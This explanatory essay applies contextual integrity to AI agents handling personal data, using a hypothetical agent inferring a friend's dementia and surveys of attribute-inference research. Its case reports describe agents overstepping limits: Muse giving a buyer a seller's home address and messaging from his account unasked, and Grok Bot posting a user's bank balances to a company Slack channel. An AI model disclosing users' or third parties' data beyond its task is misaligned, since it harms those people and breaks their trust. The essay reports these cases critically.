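# How AI agents should handle personal information when no social norm covers what they can do with it

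## Information flows and the norms that govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as email, search, files and payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs in a loop, so it can take a step, check the result and take the next one while its user is asleep or at work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such assistants by their function of planning and executing sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations.

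Most errands that AI agents run for people involve personal information. An agent booking a medical appointment has to tell the clinic something about the patient, and one organising a surprise birthday party has to tell the guests something about the person it is for. People handle such disclosures by following rules that are mostly unwritten, and an agent can often follow the same rules. But agents can also do things with personal information that nobody had in mind when those rules formed, and then it is unclear how they should behave.

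### What an agent can reach, and whose information it is

Consumer AI agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta launched one called Muse and OpenAI announced its own, called dots. Each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and can reach over 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Google lets users connect its Gemini assistant to their Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and saved Search and Maps data. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he would like an agent's help but will not give the current products access to email accounts, banking details or health records (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*).

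An agent given access for a task tends to get more information than the task needs. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that an agent with access to a credit card also gets every past transaction on it and reads them all in under a second. The user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen.

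Several parties have a stake in how an agent handles personal information. The user is the person the agent works for, the developer builds the agent, and the deployer puts it into service. The developer and deployer may be the same company, or the deployer may be, for example, a bank that offers its customers an outside supplier's agent. Deployers have legal duties of their own. *Tech futures*, a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stated that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also listed the concentration of personal information in assistants among the new risks.

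An agent's work also affects third parties, people who are not its user, developer or deployer. When an agent reads a user's inbox, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you", as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips, and those people may never have agreed to that.

A data subject is the person a piece of information is about. If a woman writes to her brother about her divorce and the brother's agent reads the message, the brother is the user and the woman is the data subject. She is also a third party, with no account with the deployer and no settings to change. Gabriel and colleagues argued that an assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so on their view the agent cannot decide what to do with her news based on the brother's convenience alone.

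### The five parameters of a flow

Privacy researchers who study these problems usually start from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Store loyalty cards and closed-circuit cameras troubled people, but the prominent theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about them. She proposed that gathering and passing on information must suit the social context in which it happens and follow that context's norms.

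A context here is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. These define a context rather than its location, so two nurses discussing a film in a hospital corridor are not engaged in healthcare. An information flow is the passing of information about a person from one party to another. An informational norm is a shared rule about who may pass what information about whom to whom, and on what terms. Some of these norms are laws, and others are unwritten, such as the norm that a friend who hears about your troubled marriage does not repeat the details.

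According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a complete description of an information flow specifies five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, with notice, by sale or under legal compulsion.

Suppose a family doctor diagnoses a patient with epilepsy and refers them to a neurologist. Months later, the patient's employer calls the neurologist to ask about the patient's absences, and the neurologist tells the employer about the epilepsy.

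| Parameter | Doctor to neurologist | Neurologist to employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Family doctor | Neurologist |
| Recipient | Specialist who will treat the patient | Patient's employer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Information type | Diagnosis of epilepsy | Diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | On request, without the patient's knowledge |

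Nearly everyone would accept the first flow and object to the second, although the information is identical. A rule that classified the diagnosis as sensitive based only on its data type could not distinguish the two flows. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) noted that regulation in the United States, the European Union, Canada and China restricts processing by class of data, and they proposed moving away from frameworks that consider data type alone.

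Changing a single parameter can also change whether a flow is acceptable. If the patient asks the neurologist to write to the employer in support of a change of shifts, the flow is unobjectionable, even though the sender, recipient, subject and information type are the same as in the right-hand column. Only the transmission principle differs.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five and often the one that matters. Nissenbaum argues that a video camera in a street changes one such principle, reciprocity, because the people on film can no longer see who is watching them. This is her reply to defenders of such cameras, who point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

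Grantham-Philips reported a similar case involving Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator. In September 2026 Robb let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew none of this until afterwards. Sellers routinely give buyers a pickup address, so the recipient, the subject and the information type were all ordinary. The missing condition was that the seller knows the buyer is coming, which is so obvious that people seldom mention it.

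There is some evidence that people judge flows this way. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which participants judged short scenarios that varied in several factors at once. All five parameters affected their judgments, and descriptions that left one out were ambiguous. These results should count for a little less because Nissenbaum is the theory's author. All five parameters also appeared in a close reading of US privacy rules for health and financial data.

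Anupam Datta, who collaborated on formal versions of the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This parameter would matter for agents because they may properly receive information for one task and then use it in another.

### Why privacy is neither secrecy nor consent

Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that the right to privacy is a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than a right to control that information or restrict access to it. Much personal information ought to flow. For example, taxpayers report their earnings to the state, and tenants show landlords their finances. They give up no privacy by doing so, because norms provide for these flows.

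She also has a strategic reason. If privacy meant not sharing information, every useful exchange would reduce privacy, and privacy would repeatedly have to be traded off against security, convenience or public health. An agent therefore doesn't protect privacy just by withholding information. If it refused to pass the epilepsy diagnosis to the neurologist, it would do nothing for the patient's privacy and would hinder the treatment.

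Many apps and websites rely on consent, but in contextual integrity it is one transmission principle among many. Some norms require the subject's consent, some require a parent's, and some require none. A tax authority, for example, does not need the taxpayer's consent. People can also object to a flow for reasons other than a lack of consent. When Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data about Facebook users, people were outraged partly because it had bypassed their consent, but they also thought it was an unacceptable recipient.

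Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, found a deeper flaw in the model of notice and consent, in which a company describes its practices and the individual accepts or declines. The model assumes that people can understand all the facts relevant to their choice when they make it, and clearer privacy policies will not make that assumption true. Robb, for example, had granted Muse an "always allow" permission on his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address, but he still believed that the agent would check with him before giving the address out. Third parties face a more basic problem because someone else clicks "allow". The brother can give an agent access to his inbox without his sister having agreed to anything.

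### When a flow breaks an entrenched norm

An entrenched norm is an informational norm, such as medical confidentiality, that people already follow and expect others to follow. Under contextual integrity, a flow that departs from such a norm, like the neurologist's conversation with the employer, is a prima facie violation. It is presumed wrong, though further argument might justify it.

Nissenbaum does not forbid every flow that breaks an entrenched norm, though a ban would be simpler and would appeal to a cautious agent. She argues that always resisting such flows would make contextual integrity "an exceedingly conservative theory", and gives two reasons why that would be a fault. New technology keeps producing new flows, and many of them may be highly beneficial. Also, a theory that always favored existing practice could only describe what people do, and could not be used to judge whether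 a norm, old or new, was any good.

The presumption favours the old norm, and whoever wants the new flow has to overcome it. Nissenbaum justifies this by arguing that an entrenched norm represents a settled balance among many interests and social ends, which people reached over time and should not discard lightly. She acknowledges the objection that many practices are entrenched because they suit the powerful. One of her own examples, the norm against asking colleagues what they earn, plausibly serves employers better than staff. She hopes that the evaluation that follows the presumption will expose bad conventions as well as bad innovations. That seems reasonable where somebody carries out the evaluation, but an agent that stopped at the presumption would keep following the bad conventions.

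The evaluation compares the old norm with the new flow in three layers, starting with the interests of those affected. If neurologists answered employers' questions, patients would risk their jobs and promotions, while employers would gain information useful for deciding whom to hire or promote. Arguments about privacy often stay at this level, with each side listing its gains and losses.

The second layer consists of ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of thought. An employer who quietly passes over an employee because of a diagnosis may be acting unfairly, however small the loss, and the employee cannot contest a reason they haven't been told.

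Nissenbaum's distinctive contribution is the third layer, the purposes of the social setting. Patients who fear that their doctors will disclose their information may lie to them, keep changing doctors or avoid medical advice altogether. Their own health suffers, and so may the health of people around them. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of healthcare, which justifies it even when an employer has a larger stake in the information than the patient does. Those purposes can also override the data subject's wishes. Nissenbaum allows a doctor to report a communicable disease to public health officials over the patient's objection, because containing disease is also a purpose of healthcare.

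The procedure does not specify how much weight each consideration should get, so two careful people could work through all three layers and still disagree. If the patient with epilepsy drives a bus, for example, the passengers have a serious interest in the employer knowing about the condition. Both people would still start from medical confidentiality, and whoever wanted to depart from it would have to justify doing so.

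Efforts to build the theory into AI systems depend even more heavily on that starting point. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that they tend to encode fixed norms, which researchers take from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or their own judgment. A fixed list will not cover cases where an agent infers a fact that nobody disclosed, combines records that nobody had combined before, or brings up what it learned in another conversation months ago.

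Thirty experts met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the security and privacy of agents, and they disagreed about what to do with the theory of contextual integrity. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report that one position was to discard it, because well-defined norms for this setting do not yet exist. Others thought its central intuition was sound and wanted to change how engineers apply it. Agents have to act before this disagreement is settled. Where an entrenched norm exists, an agent can follow it unless there are strong reasons not to. Where none exists, the agent needs another way to decide.

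## What it means for a flow to have no norm

A norm gap exists when no entrenched norm permits or forbids a given information flow. The term applies only to a single flow with all five of its parameters specified. Health data as a whole can't have a norm gap, and neither can AI agents in general, because some flows of health data through agents have clear norms and others have none.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to organise a reunion of university friends, and the agent reads fifteen years of the group's messages to work out when they could meet and what they like. In the last two years one friend, Daniel, has begun to repeat stories, confuse names and use a smaller vocabulary. No single message looks odd, but together they suggest early dementia, and the agent could tell the woman this. Friends have norms for when one of them is visibly forgetful. They might speak to him or his wife, and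 they don't joke about it to strangers. They have no norm for a suspicion of illness that none of them could have formed by reading their messages normally.

Telling the user would be a capability-enabled flow, one that exists only because an agent can infer, combine or remember more than people ordinarily could. Norms develop around what people actually do, so these flows are the most likely to have no norm. But an old norm can still cover a capability-enabled flow. If the agent emailed its suspicion to Daniel's employer, it would break a well-known norm, even if its method of forming the suspicion was new.

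### Broken, conflicting and unknown norms

Many of the reasons agents mishandle personal information have nothing to do with a missing norm. For example, Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the agent posted Mac's balances, under Mac's name, to an executive channel on his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The post was a "monthly financial audit" that itemised his spending on a home gym. When Mac complained, the bot replied "That's on me" and offered to delete the post. According to Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, the leak came after agents had shared one cloud computer.

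The agent broke a clear norm about a familiar kind of flow. People have let bookkeepers see their accounts for centuries, and a bookkeeper who pinned a client's balance to the office noticeboard would have no defence. Nissenbaum observes that people commonly react to a breach of a norm with surprise, shame or anger, and Mac's messages show all three. One man's reaction is weak evidence by itself, but it is hard to imagine a colleague defending the post. The remedy is better engineering, such as keeping an agent's private work apart from its office work, and it doesn't require anyone to settle an ethical question first.

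A conflict between norms is different from the absence of a norm. A neurologist whose epileptic patient drives a bus, for example, has to weigh medical confidentiality against the duty to protect the passengers. Societies often settle a recurring conflict with another norm, such as the rule that doctors report contagious diseases. An agent that mistook a conflict for an absence of norms would ignore both norms and whatever people had learned about balancing them.

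A gap is harder to distinguish from a norm that the agent doesn't know. Norms may differ between cultures, as Nissenbaum notes, and some are known only locally. In Norway, for example, taxpayers can look up one another's income on the tax authority's website, and the authority tells people who has searched for them. An agent that had learned American norms might treat such a search as a violation, or might find no rule and conclude that none existed, and a Norwegian could correct it. The agent would be about as uncertain if there were a real gap, so its uncertainty is poor evidence of one. A gap exists only if nobody who knows the setting well could supply the rule.

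The rule also doesn't have to be specific. Nissenbaum points out that norms govern a courtroom in detail and a party only loosely. A loose norm against embarrassing one's host rules out mentioning the host's overdraft at dinner, even though no one has written that down.

### Whether permission for the facts is permission for what follows

Some people would deny that inference can create a norm gap at all. They could argue as follows.

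1. The user may hold certain facts about a person, because a norm permits the flow that delivered them.
2. An inference takes in nothing further about that person. It only works out what the facts already imply.
3. Nobody needs permission to think about what they properly know.
4. Therefore, whoever may hold the facts may also hold whatever follows from them.

On this argument, the woman has as much right to the agent's suspicion about Daniel as she has to his messages. A shop that is allowed to record purchases would also be allowed to keep its guess that a customer is pregnant, as the US retailer Target did. American law has sometimes come close to this reasoning. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. The US government later relied on that decision to defend collecting call records in bulk,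 although such records can reveal far more than a list of numbers.

The argument gets most of its appeal from the claim that thinking needs no permission, but that claim protects only a person's thoughts. People can't help drawing conclusions, and a rule against noticing things would be oppressive and unenforceable. An agent's conclusions, however, usually end up in a message to the user, a stored memory or a log that the deployer can read, and information about Daniel has then passed from one party to another. Even if the woman would have been free to think that Daniel was ill, it doesn't follow that her agent is free to tell her.

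An inference adds nothing new only when it is a strict deduction. Daniel's messages do not imply that he has dementia. The agent reaches that conclusion by adding what it learned in training about how illness changes other people's language, and the result is a probability that could well be wrong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call a common fault in such work "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex trait to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. An agent that passes on a bad inference has created a new claim about someone, which nobody gave the user permission to hold.

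The conclusion is doubtful even when the deduction is certain. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison gives an example in *Privacy and the Limits of Law* (1980). Guests at a party ask a priest whether he has heard anything remarkable in confession, and he says that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. A little later, a man arrives and tells the guests that he was the first person to confess to the priest. The guests can now deduce that he committed a murder.

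Every guest now knows that the man is a murderer. The priest named nobody, and the man only mentioned an old acquaintance. Each remark seems harmless alone, but together they leave no doubt. The norm protecting what people say in confession is among the strictest there is, and it would be strange to say it stopped applying because the guests worked out the answer themselves. The example is slightly imperfect, because Catholic law forbids a priest to betray a penitent in any way, and a strict reader could say the priest was already at fault. But the man's remark was blameless, and without it the guests would have learned nothing about him.

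Nissenbaum replies to this argument by saying that norms don't carry over from data to the facts inferred from it, or from those facts back to the data. She pictures data as a food chain, in which analysis derives higher-order information, such as an illness, from lower-order information, such as a list of telephone calls. The illness is a different type of information from the calls. Since information type is one of the parameters that define a flow, a flow of the inferred fact is a new flow, and people have to judge it on its own.

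Telephone records show how a norm can cover data without covering what can be inferred from it. A phone company may record which numbers a subscriber calls and for how long, because it has to send a bill. If the subscriber calls an oncology clinic, then a wig shop, then a hospice, the company could guess that someone in the household has cancer. The norm that lets it keep these records for billing does not permit it to compile a list of subscribers who are probably ill.

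The reply also applies in the other direction. The US government used to assign Social Security numbers partly by the place and order of application, and Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross showed in 2009 that a person's date and state of birth were often enough to guess much of the number. Americans guard their Social Security numbers because thieves use them to open accounts. If the strict norm for the number also applied to the facts that reveal it, people would have to keep their birthdays secret too. It made more sense to change how the government assigned the numbers, which it did in 2011.

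The reply isn't always a reason for caution, because the inferred fact sometimes has a looser norm than the facts behind it. A farm supplier ordinarily keeps its customers' orders to itself. But some fertiliser can be made into explosives, and if a customer with no land orders a large amount of it along with other suspicious supplies, the supplier may rightly tell the police what it suspects. The police have a claim to that suspicion, but not to the supplier's records of everyone's orders.

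In many cases, permission to have the facts also covers the conclusion drawn from them. Patients describe their symptoms so that a doctor will infer what is wrong. The doctor may hold the diagnosis because the norms of healthcare provide for it, not because inference from permitted facts is always allowed. This answers a practical worry about Nissenbaum's position, that an agent makes too many inferences during one errand to evaluate them all. Most are inferences that the user asked for or that the agent uses only for the task.

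The general principle also has an absurd consequence if AI becomes good enough at inference. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a belief, common among both enthusiasts and despairing privacy scholars, that AI can infer "everything from everything". If that were true, the argument from permission would let anyone who may hold one fact about a person hold all of them. If strict norms instead passed from inferred facts to the facts they were inferred from, every fact would be as sensitive as the worst thing it could reveal, and nobody could disclose anything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum doubt that AI can infer that much, and they call giving up on categories of data because of this belief "privacy nihilism". But a rule for agents shouldn't depend on inference staying weak, and judging each new flow separately avoids both results.

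### When nobody can find a norm

Judging the new flow on its own requires finding the norm that governs it, but Nissenbaum concedes that a relevant entrenched norm may be impossible to locate. This is a difficulty for contextual integrity because the flow neither fits nor breaches a norm if no norm governs it.

She can't mean that every flow no norm covers is appropriate, though one of her formulations implies this if read literally. She writes that people judge flows appropriate insofar as they conform to the norms, "or at least do not contravene" them, and a flow that no norm covers contravenes nothing. But she developed the theory to explain what was wrong with new practices, and the literal reading would make the newest practices the safest from criticism.

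Engelmann and Nissenbaum separate a flow's appropriateness, which depends on existing norms, from its legitimacy, which depends on whether the flow can be justified. Where no norm exists, appropriateness can be indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about whether the flow is appropriate. People can still assess whether it is legitimate by looking at the interests, values and social purposes it affects.

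Daniel might gain from early treatment and time to plan, but he might also lose his friends' confidence over a wrong guess. The woman wanted a restaurant booking and has little need for the information. Daniel has a claim to hear such news first, and from someone he chose to consult, so telling her would compromise his autonomy. Friendship also depends on people writing to each other carelessly, which they would stop doing if every message were screened for signs of illness. But friends are supposed to look out for each other, which counts in favor of disclosure. On balance, the agent would have a hard time justifying telling the woman while it plans her party. If Daniel had asked his own agent to read the same messages, a private suggestion that he see a doctor would be easier to defend.

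So flows that have no norm can still be ranked by legitimacy, but this assessment doesn't give people everything a norm would. A norm is shared, so the data subject can expect others to follow it and can complain when they don't. Daniel can't know what his friends' agents will conclude about him or whom they will tell, even if each agent reasons well. The assessors may also disagree. Nissenbaum describes the purposes of a social setting as its most important feature and often the most disputed. In healthcare, people who agree that the aim is to prevent and cure disease still argue about whether prevention or cure matters more.

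Gaps can come from raw data as well as from inference. Mouse clicks, motion detector signals and bare GPS coordinates appear to mean nothing by themselves, and Nissenbaum argues that they therefore escape privacy norms entirely. A norm has to refer to some type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and a string of coordinates isn't yet information of any such type. She regards this as a greater challenge to her theory than inference. An agent that watches its user's screen may collect a lot of this data before anyone, including the developer, knows what it could reveal.

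### The objection that norms already apply

Some philosophers are suspicious of claims that norms are missing. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that people who work on AI ethics too readily treat AI as new moral ground where they have to invent the rules, and that they neglect the norms that doctors, social scientists and others have already developed, often after painful failures. He thinks this attitude can make it seem legitimate for developers to ignore those norms, as many already did.

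His examples are persuasive. Companies promote chatbots for people in distress as comparable to therapy, then share what users tell them for purposes such as targeted advertising. The nonprofit Crisis Text Line faced criticism for sharing its users' data with a for-profit company it had spun off. Therapists have long had strict norms of confidentiality, and someone who offers to do a therapist's job has no obvious reason to be exempt from them, even if a company could describe this as an open question about a new technology.

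Mussgnug also looks beyond norms about information. In differential diagnosis, psychiatrists rule out possible conditions one by one before settling on one, and they weigh the harm that a label can do to a patient. An AI system that diagnoses from statistical correlations does neither. He finds the same carelessness in international development, where developers train models to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data without checking the measurements they train on. Research he cites found that such models underestimated extreme poverty, so aid could go to the wrong places.

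In Daniel's case, there may be no norm about who can receive an agent's suspicion of dementia, but there are well-established norms about how to reach a diagnosis, and an agent reading party messages meets none of them. So even when a flow has no informational norm, other norms can still give the agent good reasons to hold back.

Even so, the objection does not rule out real gaps. In the cases Mussgnug describes, the AI system takes over a recognisable job in a recognisable setting. A personal agent often has no such job, so there may be no profession whose norms it should inherit. In one afternoon it may read messages from a friend, a bank and a school, and a human assistant with the same access couldn't have kept fifteen years of them all in mind at once. Mussgnug calls his position only moderately conservative and accepts that established norms can be misguided. But he does establish that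 anyone who claims to have found a gap should have to show that they looked for existing norms first.

The experts in Valencia who wanted to discard contextual integrity held nearly the opposite view, that agents mostly lack norms to follow. They would have a point if most of what agents do had no norm, because a theory that judges flows by existing norms would then repeatedly give no answer. But contextual integrity immediately explains Mac's case, and we can assess whether a flow is legitimate without an existing norm. Any replacement would also need a way to judge flows that have no precedent, and it would have to either borrow the interests, values and purposes that contextual integrity already uses or do without them.

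### A test for a real gap

If an agent thinks no norm applies when one does, it will start deliberating about things it should never do, and its deployer will gain an excuse. If it fails to notice that no norm applies, it will use the closest rule with more confidence than is justified. The following checks catch most mistakes of both kinds.

1. State the flow in full, including who would receive the information and on what terms. If the agent can't do this, it is missing facts about the situation and should get them before it asks about norms.
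2. Ask what job the agent is doing and what people would expect of a human in that job. Include laws, professional standards and loose norms such as tact.
3. Ask whether someone who knows the family, workplace or country well could supply a rule. If so, the agent has only failed to learn it.
4. Check whether several norms apply and disagree. If so, the task is to weigh them.
5. Check that any permission covers this very flow, and not merely the facts from which the agent derived it. The same goes for any prohibition.

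If none of the five checks turns up a norm, the flow has none. Mac's bank balances fail the second check because any bookkeeper would have known what to do with them. The suspicion about Daniel passes all five. His friends could say how they treat a forgetful friend, but they would probably disagree about who should hear about an illness that only software had detected.

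## Inferring what nobody disclosed

"Inference" covers four separate acts: drawing a conclusion, recording it, acting on it and telling someone. The agent that read fifteen years of messages for the reunion could do any of these with its suspicion that Daniel has dementia.

| Act | What the agent might do about Daniel | Is it an information flow? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a conclusion | Work out from his messages that he may have dementia | Only if the agent itself counts as a recipient |
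| Recording it | Write the suspicion in a log or a memory file | Yes, to anyone who can read the file |
| Acting on it | Choose a quiet restaurant near his home | Not in itself, but people may guess the reason |
| Telling someone | Mention the suspicion to the user | Yes |

An agent that suspects something about a person usually records the suspicion. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and deployers often keep that text to monitor the agent. If the agent also saves the suspicion as a memory, it may come up again in an unrelated task.

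An agent can hurt someone by acting on what it inferred, even if it tells nobody. If the agent leaves Daniel off its list of possible speakers because of what it inferred about his health, he loses the chance to speak, even though his friends learn nothing about his health. Contextual integrity is a theory of how information flows, so it doesn't directly cover this kind of harm. That is a reason to add the sixth parameter Datta proposed, for how the recipient uses the information.

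An agent's actions can also reveal what it has inferred about someone. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models as assistants answering routine messages about hotels, flights and meals. Each simulated user's stored history pointed to one sensitive fact that the task did not require, such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. A second model then read the assistant's reply and guessed the fact. When the instructions warned against oversharing, three of the five assistants named the fact in under 1% of cases, but the second model still guessed it correctly in 16% to 25%. Many of the clues were extras the task didn't need, such as a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medication.

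Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of five replies let a model identify the fact within three guesses. The model was instructed to pry, and a hotel clerk would probably try less hard. Still, the assistant could have just asked whether the room had a fridge.

People seem to care which of the four acts takes place. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 conclusions a model had drawn from their own chat histories. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the chatbot's provider using a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside apps acting on it. Someone in Daniel's position might be less comfortable, because these users were judging conclusions about themselves from a service they had chosen, and he had no such choice.

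### Whether an AI that tells no one has intruded

If the agent draws its conclusion about Daniel but keeps no record and tells nobody, whether it has already intruded on him depends partly on whether an AI can count as an observer. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish weak access, which is merely acquiring someone's personal information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. An unwatched security camera has weak access, while a neighbour looking through the window has strong access. Strong access can matter in itself because people care how others see them, whereas weak access matters because of what it can lead to, such as an algorithm refusing someone a mortgage.

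Register and colleagues describe two views of what strong access requires. If it requires only understanding the meaning of the information, AI agents may be capable of it relatively soon. If it requires conscious experience, that is less likely, though they don't rule it out. They don't decide between the two views, but they point out a possible benefit if agents have only weak access. An AI therapist with secure records could then help people who can't bear to have another person know their troubles.

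An agent that can explain which changes in Daniel's messages suggest dementia does much of what people ordinarily call understanding. But people mind being understood by others largely because they have to live with those others' opinions. Daniel has to do that with his friends, but not with software that plans parties. So even if the agent does understand him, its conclusion seems only a slight intrusion as long as it doesn't pass it on.

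Inferring something sensitive about a person may be a problem even if the agent never reveals it. People may censor themselves if they expect software to assess them, whether or not the software is conscious. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read patients' minds. Even if the doctor tells no one, mind-reading might break the norm that patients choose what to disclose. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't search for sensitive conclusions that its task doesn't need. If it comes across one by accident, for example while looking for a free weekend, it hasn't yet done anything wrong.

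### The Target case

Businesses acted on inferences like these long before language models. Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in February 2012 that Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, had found about 25 products that together indicated whether a shopper was pregnant. Pole started with women who had told Target their due dates by joining its baby registry. They tended to buy unscented lotion early in the second trimester, for example, and mineral supplements in the first twenty weeks. Target used the resulting pregnancy scores to time its coupons.

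Duhigg also told the now-famous story of a man who went to a Target store near Minneapolis to complain that the company was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was pregnant and due in August.

The scoring programme is reasonably well documented, because Pole described it on the record before Target stopped him from talking. The story about the father is less well supported, since it came from one unnamed employee and Duhigg named neither the father nor the daughter. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, without saying which. The economist Tim Harford later pointed out that nobody hears about the women who got the coupons and weren't pregnant. The case is therefore good evidence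 that Target scored its customers, but not that the scores were accurate.

According to a Target executive, also unnamed, the company found that some women reacted badly to the coupons. It then began printing them beside offers for lawn mowers, wine glasses and the like, so that the baby products seemed to be there by chance. Target still inferred which customers were pregnant, recorded it and acted on it, but now hid this from them.

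### What models infer from ordinary text

Target needed the purchase records of many women whose due dates it knew. A language model doesn't need such a dataset, because it has already learned from its training text which details go with which kinds of people. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. It tested whether models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of the attributes right on its first guess. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

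More recent studies have examined conversations with chatbots. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person while another played a supportive chatbot. A third model read each conversation and tried to recover 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and use of medication. It recovered 33% to 41% of each profile. When it guessed, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed something sensitive about the person's mental health, and short conversations were not clearly safer than long ones.

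The simulated people had instructions to treat their personal information as private, which makes the result more worrying. But a model given a profile may give clearer hints than a real person would. Wang and colleagues found, however, that the overall amount of disclosure was comparable to that in real counselling transcripts.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the writer's demographics. A model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. It usually settled on a correct answer within the first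 5% of a history.

For age, Llama 3.3 scored 0.51, barely better than the 0.48 of a conventional statistical method. Llama 3.3 is well behind current models, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do now.

Current models can sometimes identify a writer from a single text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This works only for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Given 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it, Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers. A stranger's agent couldn't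 identify Daniel from his private messages in this way, though it might by linking them to other records.

Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to infer personal attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally inferred attributes better than smaller ones from the same family, which suggests that the ability comes with general competence. Requests for inferences also look harmless, so models seldom refuse them.

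*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to protect the writer instead. Its method rewrites revealing words and adds a string of text that makes the model decline to answer. On open models, this cut inference accuracy from about 50% to under 5%. Creating the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, however, so only the rewriting can be used against closed models. Daniel would also have had to apply the method to fifteen years of messages before sending them.

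### Locating a photograph

Many people know to remove the coordinates that phones often store in a picture's file, but a model can also work out the location from the picture itself, using road markings, plants, architecture and the angle of the sun. In 2023, researchers at Stanford built a specialised system called PIGEON, and over 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location. It also won six matches against one of the best professional players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street-level photographs.

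Ordinary chatbots gained the ability to work out where a photo was taken in April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model. The model could crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasoned, and users were soon asking it to locate restaurants and street corners. An agent in 2026 can also check its guess against maps and property listings, which makes an approximate location much more useful. Published accuracy figures go out of date quickly, and PIGEON's no longer show what current systems can do.

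*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe et al., 2024) found that models could infer attributes such as the owner's sex, age and income with up to 77.6% accuracy from photographs in which the owner did not appear.

Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner posts a photo of the view from her new balcony. Anyone may admire the view, but helping her former partner find her home would break a clear norm. He could ask his agent where the photo was taken in the same words a tourist would use to ask about a photo of a beach. In a case like this, the norm exists, but the agent lacks the facts it needs to recognize that the norm applies.

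### Unsound inferences

Some claims about what AI can infer don't hold up. Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss a well-known 2017 study that claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photographs. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and used the answers to sort them into depressed and healthy. A clinician would use such a questionnaire alongside interviews, examinations and a medical history, so at best the model learned to predict a questionnaire result. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the general fault conceptual overfitting.

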